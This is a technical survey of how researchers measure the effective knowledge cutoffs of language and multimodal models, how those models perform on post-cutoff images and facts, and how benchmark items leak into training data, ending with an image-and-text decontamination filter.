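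Here p is the probability the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gave every token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have 1.

Suppose a football club replaces its manager in 2021 and editors update its Wikipedia article. A model trained mostly on the older article assigns a higher probability to the old manager's name than to the new one's, so its perplexity is lower on the 2019 version than on the 2022 version. A single article is weak evidence because an edit may also make the prose more or less predictable, so Cheng and colleagues averaged over thousands of articles.

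They took about 5,000 of the most edited Wikipedia articles and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version, discarded the highest and lowest 2.5% of values in each month, and averaged the rest. If P(m) is the average for month m, the relative perplexity is

r(m) = [P(m) − min P] / [max P − min P]

The minimum and maximum are taken over all months, so r runs from 0 in the best-predicted month to 1 in the worst. This scaling lets researchers compare curve shapes across models whose raw perplexities differ. The effective cutoff is the month in which r is 0. Some curves have a broad trough instead of a sharp minimum, and for these the effective cutoff is better read as a range of dates.

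Perplexity on news articles has to be interpreted slightly differently because the articles are not rewritten every month. Cheng and colleagues took 500 *New York Times* articles from each month between January 2016 and July 2020 and looked for the point where perplexity began to rise. For models trained on the Pile, an open text collection, it rose in early 2020, when the collection's web data ends.

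The Wikipedia results varied much more:

| Model | Wikipedia copy that developers included | Best-predicted Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, GPT-Neo, GPT-J | March 2020 | March 2020 |
| FalconRW | None | Around January 2020 |
| RedPajama | March 2023 | Mid-2019 |
| LLaMA | August 2022 | A few months before RedPajama's |

RedPajama's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was more than three years earlier than the date of the copy its developers deliberately included. FalconRW's developers excluded every page from wikipedia.org, but the dataset still had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia because other websites copy Wikipedia's text.

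The method is fairly robust. Within each of the Pythia and LLaMA families, models of different sizes had their minima at the same dates. Using 100 articles per month gave much the same result as using 5,000, but with 50 the curves became less consistent.

### Why newer data can leave a model with older knowledge

To explain the mismatches, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of open training data for text resembling their Wikipedia articles. They assigned each match to the month whose version of the article was closest, measured by how many characters they would have to change to turn one into the other. The months with the most matches tended to be the ones the models predicted best.

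One cause is that new crawls contain old pages. Common Crawl, which regularly publishes copies of part of the public web, saves whatever its crawler finds, including copies of Wikipedia articles that other sites made years earlier. Its 2023 data includes article versions from as early as 2016. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's training data came from before 2023.

The other cause is imperfect deduplication, meaning that developers did not remove all repeated text. Their programs often missed near-copies that differed only in spacing or citation numbers, and some exact copies survived in RedPajama's data. As a result, old versions of Wikipedia pages appeared many times, while the newest version usually appeared once.

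Removing duplicates can make the mismatch worse, as it did for Pythia. The Pile deliberately included its March 2020 Wikipedia three times, which gave Pythia a sharp minimum at that date. Deduplicating the Pile removed the extra copies but left many older versions from the web. The version of Pythia trained on the deduplicated data had a less sharp minimum at an earlier date.

Perplexity shows which version of a source a model predicts best, but the model may have learned later facts from other sources. RedPajama may predict the 2019 version of an article best and still give correct facts about a 2022 event because it was trained on a news report about it. The method also requires the probability of each token in a given text, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models.

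### Dated questions

Later researchers avoided both problems by asking questions about dated facts and finding the date after which the answers got worse. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) started from about 80,000 news items published between 2021 and 2025. A language model drafted about 8,400 questions, and the researchers kept 1,713 that people could not reliably have answered before the event. The same language model scored each answer from 0 to 2 for agreement with a reference answer. The researchers used a statistical procedure to find the dates at which a tested model's average score changed abruptly.

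Their results confirm that reported cutoffs vary in accuracy. Grok 4's score stayed around 1.67 until November 2024, its reported cutoff. The score of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B dropped in September 2023, ten months before its reported cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4's score dropped twice, from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023 and then to 0.05 in December 2024, one month before its reported cutoff.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several drops in one model may correspond to separate stages of training. This is doubtful for the first drop, which falls on 19 or 26 February 2023 in eleven of the models they tested. Those models come from nine developers, which are unlikely to have all ended a training stage at about the same time. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in a web source that all the developers used, seems a more likely cause.

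*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) controls for question difficulty by giving the same questions to older models. It has 200 multiple-choice finance questions for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. GPT-6 Astra's accuracy fell by 50.2 points between the first four and last four months of the period it was tested on. The accuracy of four Qwen2.5 models, all released before that period, fell by an average of only 3.9 points, so harder questions explain little of Astra's decline.

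For each model, Li and colleagues fitted a curve that starts at a high level, declines in a straight line and then stays at a low level. They took the first month at the low level as the measured cutoff date.

| Model | Reported knowledge cutoff | Last training data | First month at the low level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 April 2026 | No later than 6 August 2026 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | Not found | June 2026 |
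| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | Not found | March 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | July 2025 | February 2025 |

These results qualify the 2024 finding that knowledge lagged surprisingly far behind the reported date. Astra had some knowledge of May 2026, a month after its reported cutoff, which fits a crawl that ended in about May. Sol's knowledge also appears to extend past its reported date, but by an uncertain amount. When Li and colleagues repeated the analysis on resampled questions, the middle 90% of Sol's estimated dates ran from March to June. Haiku 4.5's measured date matches its reliable date and not its training date five months later, which supports the use of a separate reliable date. This estimate is also rough, with a range from July 2024 to April 2025.

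The subject of the test questions can change the measured cutoff more than the method does. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested models on dated US financial facts, such as monthly inflation and share prices. Llama 3.3 70B did no better than chance on facts from after mid-2021, although Meta reports a cutoff of December 2023. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the last drop for the same model was in September 2023. Exact monthly figures are presumably harder to retain than major news, so neither date applies to everything the model knows.

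Asking a model for its own cutoff is much less useful. GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, two years before its measured drop. Qian and colleagues asked GPT-5 to choose a value and to say whether it knew that value. It claimed to know only 38% of the facts but correctly answered 76% of the questions where repeating the previous month's value would fail. When GPT-5 was told to answer as if on a past date, the share of facts it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed.

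Letting a model decline to answer can also distort its measured cutoff. When Astra had to choose an answer, it correctly answered 53.8% of Li and colleagues' questions from January to September 2026. When it could reply "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and its accuracy fell to 3.5%. A tester who allowed that reply and counted it as wrong would mainly have measured how often Astra declined to answer.

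### Why recent months are thinly covered

Even when a crawl includes every page available on its last day, it contains less about recent events than about older ones, because people keep writing about an event long after it happens. An election, for example, leads to news reports in its first week, then to analyses, encyclopedia articles, court cases and comparisons with the next election.

Suppose an event produces 1,000 web pages in its first month and 100 in each later month. A crawl that ends two years after the event can contain 3,300 pages about it. The same crawl can contain at most 1,000 pages about an equally important event from its final month, and fewer if that event came late in the month. A model trained on this crawl gets fewer examples of the recent event, so it is less likely to learn the details.

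This would produce a gradual decline before the cutoff, and Li and colleagues found one in some models. Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall after October 2025, eight months before the end of its training data. Thin coverage probably explains part of that decline, although Li and colleagues did not count pages to check. Grok 4 showed no such long decline on Pęzik and colleagues' questions, which were based on news stories. On average, ten news outlets had covered each story, so there may have been enough pages about even the most recent ones.

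Images probably have the same problem. When a product launches, most photographs of it on the web are the maker's own, taken from a few flattering angles. Photographs of it scratched, partly hidden or on a kitchen table appear later, as people buy it. A model trained just after the launch may recognize the product in an advertisement but not in an ordinary photograph.

### The several cutoffs of one multimodal model

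Each part of a multimodal model can have its own cutoff. The vision encoder's corpus limits which visual differences it has learned to represent. The image-text pairs used to connect the encoder to the language backbone limit which names the model can attach to those representations. The backbone's own corpus limits which facts the model has learned about the things named. Post-training data may add newer examples, usually in much smaller amounts.

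Developers often reuse an existing encoder, as DatologyAI did with Google's SigLIP2, so the encoder can be much older than the finished model. Anthropic describes Opus 5's training corpus, which includes more than a billion images, as datasets "with varying publication and cut-off dates", but gives no separate date for the images.

Llama 3.2-Vision is built on the language model Llama 3.1, which has a reported knowledge cutoff of December 2023. Pęzik and colleagues, who are outside researchers, found that Llama 3.1's knowledge of news last dropped in March 2023 for the 8-billion-parameter version and in September 2023 for the 70-billion-parameter version. The vision models probably inherited similar limits on what they know from text, but their limits for pictures could be earlier or later.

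To see what separate cutoffs do, take an invented phone that goes on sale in June 2025 and an invented model with these dates:

| Part of the model | Data ends | What it could learn about the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | December 2023 | Nothing |
| Image-text pairs joining the parts | June 2024 | Nothing |
| Language backbone | March 2026 | Name, price, reviews, written descriptions |
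| Post-training | May 2026 | Possibly a few facts or pictures |

The developer would probably report March 2026 as the cutoff. If a user types the phone's name and asks what it costs, the model can answer from the backbone's training text. If the user shows a photograph and asks which phone it is, the encoder still produces useful vectors, because it was trained on images of many phones and can represent a dark rectangle with three lenses. But no training pair links this arrangement of lenses to the new name, so the model is likely to name an older phone that looks similar, then give that phone's price.

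The model can still succeed indirectly. If the phone's name is printed on the box in the photograph, the model can read it and recall other facts about the phone. If reviewers wrote that this was the first phone with three lenses in a triangle, the backbone may infer the name from the lens arrangement. A new politician's face would be harder to identify, because articles rarely describe a face well enough to tell it from thousands of others.

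Even with an old encoder, a model could learn to attach the phone's name to the encoder's vectors if the developer added labelled photographs of the phone in a later training stage. This requires the encoder to represent the phone differently from its rivals. If it gives two phones almost identical vectors, new captions can't separate them, and the developer has to train the encoder further.

A wrong answer about a photograph of the phone could mean that the model's training text did not cover the phone, or that it did but the model failed to recognize the phone in the image. A tester can distinguish these cases by asking about the same phone in several ways. A correct answer to the typed question shows that the backbone has learned about the product. If the model then fails on a photograph without lettering but succeeds when the name is visible, the gap is in visual recognition.

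### Measuring an effective cutoff for images

All four measurements above used only text, even for Astra and other models that accept images. They estimate the cutoff for what the models learned from text, which may differ by years from the cutoff for what they can recognize in images.

Images have no equivalent of Wikipedia's monthly versions, so applying Cheng and colleagues' method to them would require dated photographs of things that change in appearance, such as a football club's shirts, a company's logo or successive models of a car. The tester would date each photograph by when the appearance it shows became public, so a photograph taken in 2026 of a 2015 car would test knowledge from 2015.

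The score has to change too. A model that takes images and answers in text gives probabilities to words but not to pictures, so nobody can measure its perplexity on a photograph. A tester could instead measure how much a photograph raises the probability of the right name:

gain = log p(name | photograph, question) − log p(name | question)

Subtracting the second term corrects for names that the backbone gives a high probability from the question alone. If the right name has a probability of 2% without the photograph and 50% with it, the gain is log 25, or about 3.2. If the photograph leaves the probability at 2%, the gain is zero. The tester would average the gain over many objects from each month and look for the date at which it falls. The photographs should contain no readable names or dates, or the model could identify the object from the text.

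For commercial models that don't provide these probabilities, the tester could use multiple-choice questions and compare accuracy with and without the photograph. With either method, the tester should also run the test on older models, as Li and colleagues did, to check whether the newer objects are simply harder to tell apart. The tester should also ask about each object by name, using text alone, and keep only the objects for which the model answers correctly. Otherwise a drop in the score could reflect the backbone's cutoff rather than the limit on what the model can recognize in photographs.

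## How models do on images from after their cutoff

Researchers first measured the effect of newer images on vision encoders alone, and later on models that answer in text. *TiC-CLIP* (Garg, Farajtabar and colleagues, 2023) dated 12.7 billion image-text pairs from 2014 to 2022 by the month each pair first appeared in Common Crawl. That month is a fair guide to when a page went online, although an old photograph can appear on a new page.

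### New things and new looks

Garg and colleagues compared OpenAI's original CLIP encoders, trained on data up to 2020, with encoders from OpenCLIP, an open-source collection whose data ran to 2022. When matching images with captions from 2021 and 2022, OpenAI's encoders lost about 8% in accuracy compared with the newer ones, and the gap was wider for captions that mentioned COVID-19. On standard tests built on ImageNet, however, OpenAI's encoders held up slightly better than the newer ones.

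The loss was uneven because later images can show either new things, whose names appear in no training caption, or familiar things that have come to look different. In the dated pairs, for example, pictures of masks shifted from masquerade masks to surgical ones, and fewer objects appeared centred on a white background. To isolate changes in appearance, Garg and colleagues collected dated pictures of ImageNet's categories, all of which have old names. The older encoders lost only about 1% on average across these categories, but about 4% on motor vehicles. They showed no comparable loss on photographs from Flickr.

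An old encoder can therefore still serve well for dogs and chairs, though not for naming a new model of car.

A model trained on a recent crawl may still lack recent visual knowledge. Garg and colleagues found preliminary evidence that filtering image-text pairs with an existing CLIP model favours older pairs.

### LiveVQA

*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces LiveVQA, a dataset for testing models that answer in text. It contains news photographs from sites such as CNN and the BBC, frames from YouTube videos, and figures from research papers, all dated between April 2024 and early May 2025. GPT-4.1 did much of the filtering and wrote the questions, and people checked samples of its work.

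Each of the 1,500 images in the test set has a recognition question and a multi-step question. The recognition question asks what the image shows, such as which place or person. The multi-step question asks for something further about the event, such as the reason for it. Fu and colleagues kept only questions that a person could answer within ten minutes using a web browser and reverse image search, which finds pages with the same or similar pictures.

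| Model | Reported cutoff | Search allowed | Recognition | Multi-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | None | 16.5% | 4.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | None | 14.4% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | None | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | Text | 15.7% | 4.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | October 2024 | Text | 13.7% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | Text | 9.0% | 1.5% |
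| o3 | June 2024 | Built-in image search | 23.3% | 15.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | June 2024 | Images and text | 37.0% | 30.4% |

These averages weight news, videos and papers equally. Two of them, both for GPT-4.1, differ noticeably from the averages Fu and colleagues print, which do not match the scores in their own columns. Fu and colleagues print 3.0% for multi-step questions without search and 33.4% for recognition with image search.

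### Why text search did not help

A model that can't name the thing in a picture has few useful words to put in a text search. Suppose a photograph shows a newly opened footbridge and the question asks which city it is in. A text search for "new footbridge opening" matches thousands of pages, but a reverse image search can lead straight to an article that names the bridge, and the model can then look up anything else it needs.

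In *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*, Jiang, Du and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with LLaVA-v1.5, an older open model. They built MMEVOKE, a set of 9,422 items about news and new Wikipedia entries from 2024 onwards, and gave the model passages found by a retrieval program. For new entries, such as a recently launched car, the model answered 9.5% of questions correctly when the program searched by text and 31.8% when it searched by image. For news, text search worked better, with 37.3% correct against 19.3% for image search, presumably because those questions contained more useful search terms. When the program searched by both, the model answered 40.7% of the whole set correctly.

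Newer models still have difficulty naming things. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on questions where it had to work out who or what a description in the question referred to, then recall a fact about it. Its accuracy was 23.8% from the image alone and 77.0% when the researchers supplied the name. The questions were not limited to recent material, so a missing name can lower a model's accuracy even on facts from well before its cutoff.

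### How far LiveVQA measures the cutoff

The low scores in LiveVQA are partly due to how Fu and colleagues chose the questions. They tested four models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and the three that the table lists without search, and removed the questions that half of them could answer. GPT-4.1's 16.5% is therefore a score on deliberately hard questions, and the model would probably do better on an ordinary sample of recent news pictures. The comparison between kinds of search is more reliable because it uses the same questions throughout, although the selection probably enlarges the gain from searching.

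The same filter may explain why later cutoffs did not bring higher scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ran seven months later than GPT-4.1's, and a good part of LiveVQA's material falls before Gemini's cutoff. But if Gemini and Claude could both answer a question about a story from the summer of 2024, the filter removed it, because those two models made up half the pool. The newer models could also have gained little extra knowledge because their training data had thin coverage of recent months.

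Questions about people distort the comparison further. On news pictures, GPT-4.1 named 6.3% of the people and Gemini 2.5 Pro 46.4%. Weaker image recognition is unlikely to explain this gap, because GPT-4.1 did better than Gemini on places, organisations, events and objects. OpenAI's o3 had even more uneven results across categories. With image search, it identified 57.4% of organisations but under 5% of people. The most likely reason is that OpenAI's models decline to identify real people by their faces. Judging from the published percentages, about 110 of the 500 news questions were about people. GPT-4.1 scored 27% on the news questions overall and Gemini 28%, but without the questions about people they would score about 33% and 23%.

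More generally, GPT-4.1 declined to answer 52.4% of questions and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 64.2%. When GPT-4.1 did answer, it was right about a third of the time. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B left only 24.0% unanswered but got 63.6% wrong. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish declining from answering wrongly, although a user would much rather be told "I don't know" than given the wrong city.

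### Facts that change

The answer to a question about a picture can change even when the picture is old and easy to recognise. *MINED* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with facts such as a footballer's club, a company's chief executive or a country's leader. It paired each question with a picture of the person or organisation and averaged the score over four versions with different wordings or images.

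The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 63.07% over eleven tasks, but that average covers much more than up-to-date knowledge. Two of the tasks test whether a model rejects questions about impossible dates, such as which club Lionel Messi will play for in 2075. Qwen2-VL 7B, a small open model, rejected more than 99% of these questions but gave the current answer to only 16.0% of the questions that asked for one.

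The more informative comparison is between tasks that ask for the same kind of fact in different ways:

| Model | Answer that is "current" | Answer during a stated period | Answer on a stated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% | 56.4% | 85.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37.6% | 37.9% | 80.9% |
| Seed-1.6-Vision | 37.2% | 41.8% | 78.7% |

Jiang and colleagues attribute the gap to the narrower scope of a question about a single date. The cutoff surely contributes, because a model's training data cannot include a transfer that happened after the cutoff. The dated questions also draw on each person's whole recorded career, so many probably concern years that the web covers thoroughly.

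A third possibility is that a model has no single date it treats as current. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) reports a test of small text models on 18 facts that recur or change regularly. For some facts, the models gave answers that were correct around the time of their 2023 cutoff, and for others they gave answers from years earlier. Rewording the prompt for the same fact could also change which year the answer came from. A model may therefore have learned the newest answer and still give an older one.

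Jiang and colleagues also sorted the wrong answers to the "current" questions. GPT-4.1 gave an outdated answer for 53.5% of the facts and an unrelated one for 18.4%. For LLaVA-v1.5 the proportions were 27.5% and 57.7%. (These are rough figures. They leave 28.0% of facts with the latest answer for GPT-4.1, counting a fact if any of the four versions produced it, and that can't be lower than an average accuracy of 37.6% on the same answers.)

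Outdated answers and answers that were never true have different causes. A model that names a footballer's previous club has very likely recognised him, but its knowledge is out of date. If it names a club he never played for, it may not have recognised him. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction for text models, between recalling someone who held a post during training and inventing someone who never held it. To tell these errors apart, a tester needs a dated list of past answers as well as the current one.

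### Newer models on LiveVQA

*MMSearch-OPD* (2026) gives LiveVQA scores for three models released in 2026:

| Model | Without tools | With search tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 73.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.0% | 87.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.1% | 88.0% |

These scores are not directly comparable with GPT-4.1's 16.5%, so they don't show that models have become four times better at recognising new things. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 15.3% and 2.7% on the two kinds of question in the original study, but *Search-RSI* (2026) lists it at 60.3%, apparently without search. A difference that large must come mostly from the questions or the grading. *MM-DeepResearch* (Yao, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier version of LiveVQA, which other recent papers may also use, and reports scores without search of 28.1% for GPT-4o and 44.4% for GPT-5.

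LiveVQA is also becoming outdated as a post-cutoff test. Its newest material is from May 2025, and the whole Gemini 3 family has a reported cutoff of January 2025, so ten of the roughly thirteen months it covers are not post-cutoff for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It may have no post-cutoff items left for GPT-5.5. Some of GPT-5.5's 73.0% score could come from ordinary knowledge of 2024 news, and some could come from training on the published questions.

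The scores are still useful for comparing the same model with and without tools. The three models are 20 points apart without tools but within 3 points of each other with search, so a tester who reported only the search scores would miss most of the difference in the models' knowledge.

### Updating the model itself

Search leaves a model's weights unchanged. A developer can instead train the model further on new material or use knowledge editing, which updates particular facts in the model by altering a few weights or attaching a separate memory.

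For MMEVOKE, Jiang and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5 on a picture and a short summary of each item, then asked the model about the item using a different picture. Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) ran similar experiments in *MMKU-Bench* on InternVL2.5, an open model from December 2024. Their new facts are about things that entered Wikipedia between February and November 2025. They created the changed facts by taking questions the model already answered correctly and having GPT-4o make up different answers, such as moving an animal's habitat from Canada to Germany.

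| Method | LLaVA-v1.5, new facts | InternVL2.5, new facts | InternVL2.5, changed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 4.9% | 5.0% | Old answers only |
| Training all weights | 18.0% | 17.4% | 35.2% |
| Training a small added set (LoRA) | 15.2% | 12.7% | 29.5% |
| Knowledge editing (WISE) | Not tested | 6.5% | 6.1% |
| Retrieval by image and text | 40.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Supplying the right passage | 56.1% | 76.0% | 67.0% |

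Training on the facts worked much less well than letting the model read them, and it did more harm. Across twelve general tests, LLaVA-v1.5 lost about 26% of its score on average with either kind of training. Its score for following instructions fell from 66.3 to 25.3 when all weights were trained, and this caused some of the other losses. For example, when asked for a one-word answer on whether a picture showed C++ code, the trained model wrote a passage about the history of a "Hello, World!" program. It may well have recognised the code, but the test counts only the requested answer.

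Mixing in old training data, called replay, prevented most of this damage. Adding old data equal to 10% of the new data cut the average loss for LoRA from 25.7% to 6.8%. More varied examples also helped the model learn. Adding other real photographs of a new thing raised accuracy by 43% in relative terms, whereas adding altered copies of the same photograph, such as rotated ones, lowered it by 47%. This fits the evidence that new pairs teach a model more than repeated ones.

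The side effects of training on recent items depend on the model and the data. After Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL on such items in the LiveVQA study, its score on MMMU, a test of university-level subjects, rose by 4.2 points. Its score on MMStar, which they use to measure visual perception, fell from 65.8% to 58.2%.

In the MMKU-Bench experiments, training on changed facts did more damage than training on new ones. InternVL2.5's score on the general test MME fell from 1,688 to 1,091 after full training on new facts, and to 499 after full training on changed ones. The changes were false, however, so they contradicted much else the model had learned. A real change, such as a new chief executive, may be easier to learn. Models taught changed facts with pictures also often failed to apply them to text questions, so a developer needs to check an update with both pictures and text.

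Knowledge editing scores much higher when researchers test one edit at a time than when edits accumulate. For MINED, Jiang and colleagues edited facts that LLaVA-v1.5 had got wrong. The best method reached 97.2% when they restored the original weights after every edit, but 54.0% when they made all the edits in sequence and tested the model at the end. Only the second procedure resembles keeping a model up to date. With the thousands of facts in MMKU-Bench, editing with WISE left general abilities nearly intact but taught the model almost nothing.

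Developers who have the original training data can do better by resuming training from the last saved version, using the new pairs together with all the old ones. In Garg and colleagues' experiments on encoders, this worked about as well as training from scratch each time and used roughly 2.5 times less compute. It still takes far more compute than adding a few thousand facts, and it changes the model broadly enough that a developer should rerun its capability and refusal tests.

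### What a test measures when the model may search

A model with search can answer a question about last week's news even though its training data doesn't cover it. The score then depends on whether the model can identify what to look for, find a page with the answer, and use that page correctly. The model's cutoff matters less, though it still affects which names the model recognises and which queries it tries.

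Ma and colleagues separate these steps with a test, VC-VQA, in which models answer the same questions with no help, with the names supplied, with the evidence supplied, and with search. The open model Qwen3.6-27B scored 46.5% with no help, 54.8% with web search, and 86.7% when given the right evidence. Most of its errors with search therefore came from failing to find the evidence. The web score fell to 48.7% without reverse image search and to 44.1% without ordinary image search, which is below the score with no help.

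Models can still answer incorrectly when given the evidence they need. On MMEVOKE, GPT-4.1 scored 39.6% with its own web search and 75.0% when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. The grading accounts for some of the 25 points it still missed, since it required the expected words to appear exactly. Outdated passages can also mislead models. In MINED, adding one to the question cut Qwen2-VL 7B's accuracy by 56% in relative terms, to 11.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro still answered 84.3% of such questions correctly. Smaller models may need protection from outdated search results, which the largest models can mostly ignore.

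Scores with search also vary with the tools. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 88.0% on LiveVQA in *MMSearch-OPD* but 67.4% in *Search-RSI*, which apparently used a different set of tools. The web also changes from week to week, so the same tools may return different pages in a repeat test. Ma and colleagues therefore also ran their questions against a fixed copy of Wikipedia with about two million entries, so that other researchers can search the same pages. Qwen3.6-27B scored 53.5% with this copy, close to its result on the live web.

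The pictures in these tests may make searching easier than it is in ordinary use. LiveVQA's news photographs come from published articles, so a reverse image search can return the article from which GPT-4.1 wrote the question. A user's own photograph of a new phone isn't on any web page, so the search has to rely on similar images. A tester can measure the difference by taking a new photograph of a phone that appears in a published one and asking the same question with each picture.

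## How test items enter training data and how they are removed

Researchers build many image benchmarks from pictures that are already on the web. Fu and colleagues, for example, used news photographs for LiveVQA. A picture may therefore enter a model's training data years before anyone writes a test question about it. The question and answer usually go online later, often on a different page.

### Routes into the training data

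In a hypothetical example, a 2021 research paper has a bar chart of electric car sales in twelve countries. In 2024, other researchers put the chart in a benchmark with the question "How many bars are taller than the bar for Norway?" and the answer "Four". A crawler could have saved the chart at any time since 2021, along with its caption and the paragraphs that discuss it.

The CharXiv benchmark uses questions about figures from research papers, and MMMU-Pro uses material from university exams, textbooks and quiz sites. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a large fraction of MMMU-Pro's images were in its training data. The images had entered mainly through textbooks, homework-help sites and crawls of documents that repackage the original material.

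Once a benchmark is public, anyone can download its questions and answers or quote them on other web pages. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, 2026) studied tests whose images and answers had been free to download for three to seven years.

Datasets also share images with each other. *ViCLIP-OT* (2026) reports that 401 of the 558 test images (71.9%) in KTVIC, a Vietnamese collection of captioned images, were near-copies of training images in another Vietnamese collection. In *FineVision*, Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues (2025) merged more than 200 public datasets into a corpus of 24 million examples. Those datasets included three common versions of AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams.

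Test items can also enter through synthetic data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, lists this route alongside web pages that quote tests and public datasets that include the test portion. If someone asks a model to write practice problems based on a benchmark, some may be close copies of the original items.

Developers sometimes knowingly train on test items. In November 2025, Anthropic corrected its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, which had stated that the model trained only on the public training puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, a test of abstract reasoning. Anthropic had actually mixed the public training and test puzzles and split them again. The score it reported is unaffected because it came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on. However, an outsider who tested the model on the public puzzles could have been measuring memory.

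### What the model can do with each part

If the training data contains the car sales chart but not the question, the model still has to count the bars. It may get some help, because the vision encoder has already processed the image and the paper's text may mention that four countries outsold Norway. The help is greater when a question only asks what a picture shows, because the original caption may give the answer. For example, a model trained on a photograph of a bridge captioned with the bridge's name has effectively been trained on the answer to "Which bridge is this?"

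If the training data contains a question about a chart and its answer, but not the chart itself, the model may repeat the answer without using the chart. This requires wording distinctive enough to identify the item. A memorized answer to "What is the title of this chart?" is of little use because the answer is different for every chart.

*MIRAGE* (2026) proposes a procedure called B-Clean for removing questions that models can answer from text alone. The researchers give several models the whole benchmark without its images, then drop every question that any model gets right. This also removes questions that models solved by common sense or luck. If five models guessed independently at questions with four options, at least one would be right about 76% of the time. The remaining test may be fair for comparing those models, but it is smaller and harder than the original.

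When a training example contains a chart, a question and the answer, the model can learn to give that answer to that chart and question. This can happen even with a stock question, because the image identifies the item. In a model built by joining separate parts, the association can form only in the stages that train on images and answers together. Those stages use much less data than pre-training, so they are the easiest to search for test items.

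### New tests made from old images

A benchmark published after a model's cutoff can still contain images from before the cutoff. *M3R-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models understand metaphors that combine pictures and words, came out in August 2026, the month after Claude Opus 5. It adds new annotations to pictures and text from six datasets that were already public. Opus 5 can't have trained on the new annotations, but its training data may well include the pictures and text.

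A benchmark's publication date therefore dates only the parts its makers created. For the car sales chart, those are the question and answer. An item copied from a university exam may have no such parts, since its image, question and answer could all have been online for years. A tester who wants an item from after the training cutoff has to date the image, question and answer separately.

### A filter that compares images and text

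Decontamination is the removal of training examples that match test items before training starts. *20/20 Vision Language Models* sets out a procedure that DatologyAI's team applied to all the training data in its curation experiments. It treats a training document x_t as contaminated by a test item x_e only if both the image and the text match:

sim(x_t, x_e) ≥ τ_I and C(x_e → x_t) ≥ τ_T

Here sim is the similarity of the two images, and C is the share of the test item's text that also appears in the training document. The default thresholds are 0.95 for images (τ_I) and 0.8 for text (τ_T).

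In the image stage, the vision encoder DINOv2 turns every training and test image into a vector. The program computes the cosine similarity between training and test vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. A document with several images is scored by the highest similarity. Any document that scores below 0.95 against every test image stays in the corpus, whatever its text.

For the remaining documents, the program compares text. It joins each question to its answer, puts everything in lower case and lists every run of n consecutive words, called an n-gram. The length n is four, or three if the test item has fewer than ten words. If N(x) is the set of n-grams in x, then

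C(x_e → x_t) = |N(x_e) ∩ N(x_t)| / |N(x_e)|

The item about Norway, including its answer, has eleven words and therefore eight runs of four words. Suppose a training document shows the same chart and contains the question and answer inside a long explanation. The document has all eight runs, so C is 1 and the program removes it. The long explanation does not lower C, because the formula divides by the length of the test item.

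The program checks the text against every test item, including those with other images. DatologyAI's team did this because several items may share an image, and the item with the closest image may have the wrong question. This makes the program slightly stricter than the formal definition, because it also removes documents that match the image of one test item and the text of another. The team preferred such mistakes to missing a real copy.

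Across 62 evaluations, the procedure removed 0.19% of the training documents. The largest shares matched VQAv2 (0.071%), a set of questions about photographs, and MathVista (0.064%), a test of mathematics with images. These percentages are a poor measure of how much of a test had leaked, because a corpus of 10 million documents could contain every item of a 1,000-item benchmark and those items would make up only 0.01% of it.

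### One image with many questions, and one question with many images

Requiring both matches is meant to handle two cases in which a single match is misleading.

Suppose the training data contains the car sales chart with the question "How many bars are taller than the bar for Sweden?" and the answer "Two". The image similarity is 1, so the document goes on to the text stage. Its text shares six of the test item's eight runs of words, the six that end before "Norway", so C is 0.75. This is just below the threshold, and the document stays in the training data. DatologyAI's team considers it a valid training example because the model learns to read the chart without learning the test answer.

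Now suppose that thousands of training charts come with the question "How many bars are shown?" and that a test item asks the same question, with the answer "6". Most of the training charts look different enough to pass the image stage, but a few may look very similar, perhaps because the same software drew them. The test item has six words, including the answer, so the program uses runs of three words and finds four of them. A similar chart with the answer "8" shares three of the four runs, which again gives 0.75, so the program keeps the document. If a similar chart also has six bars, all four runs match and the program wrongly removes it. If the program compared only the questions, it would remove every similar chart.

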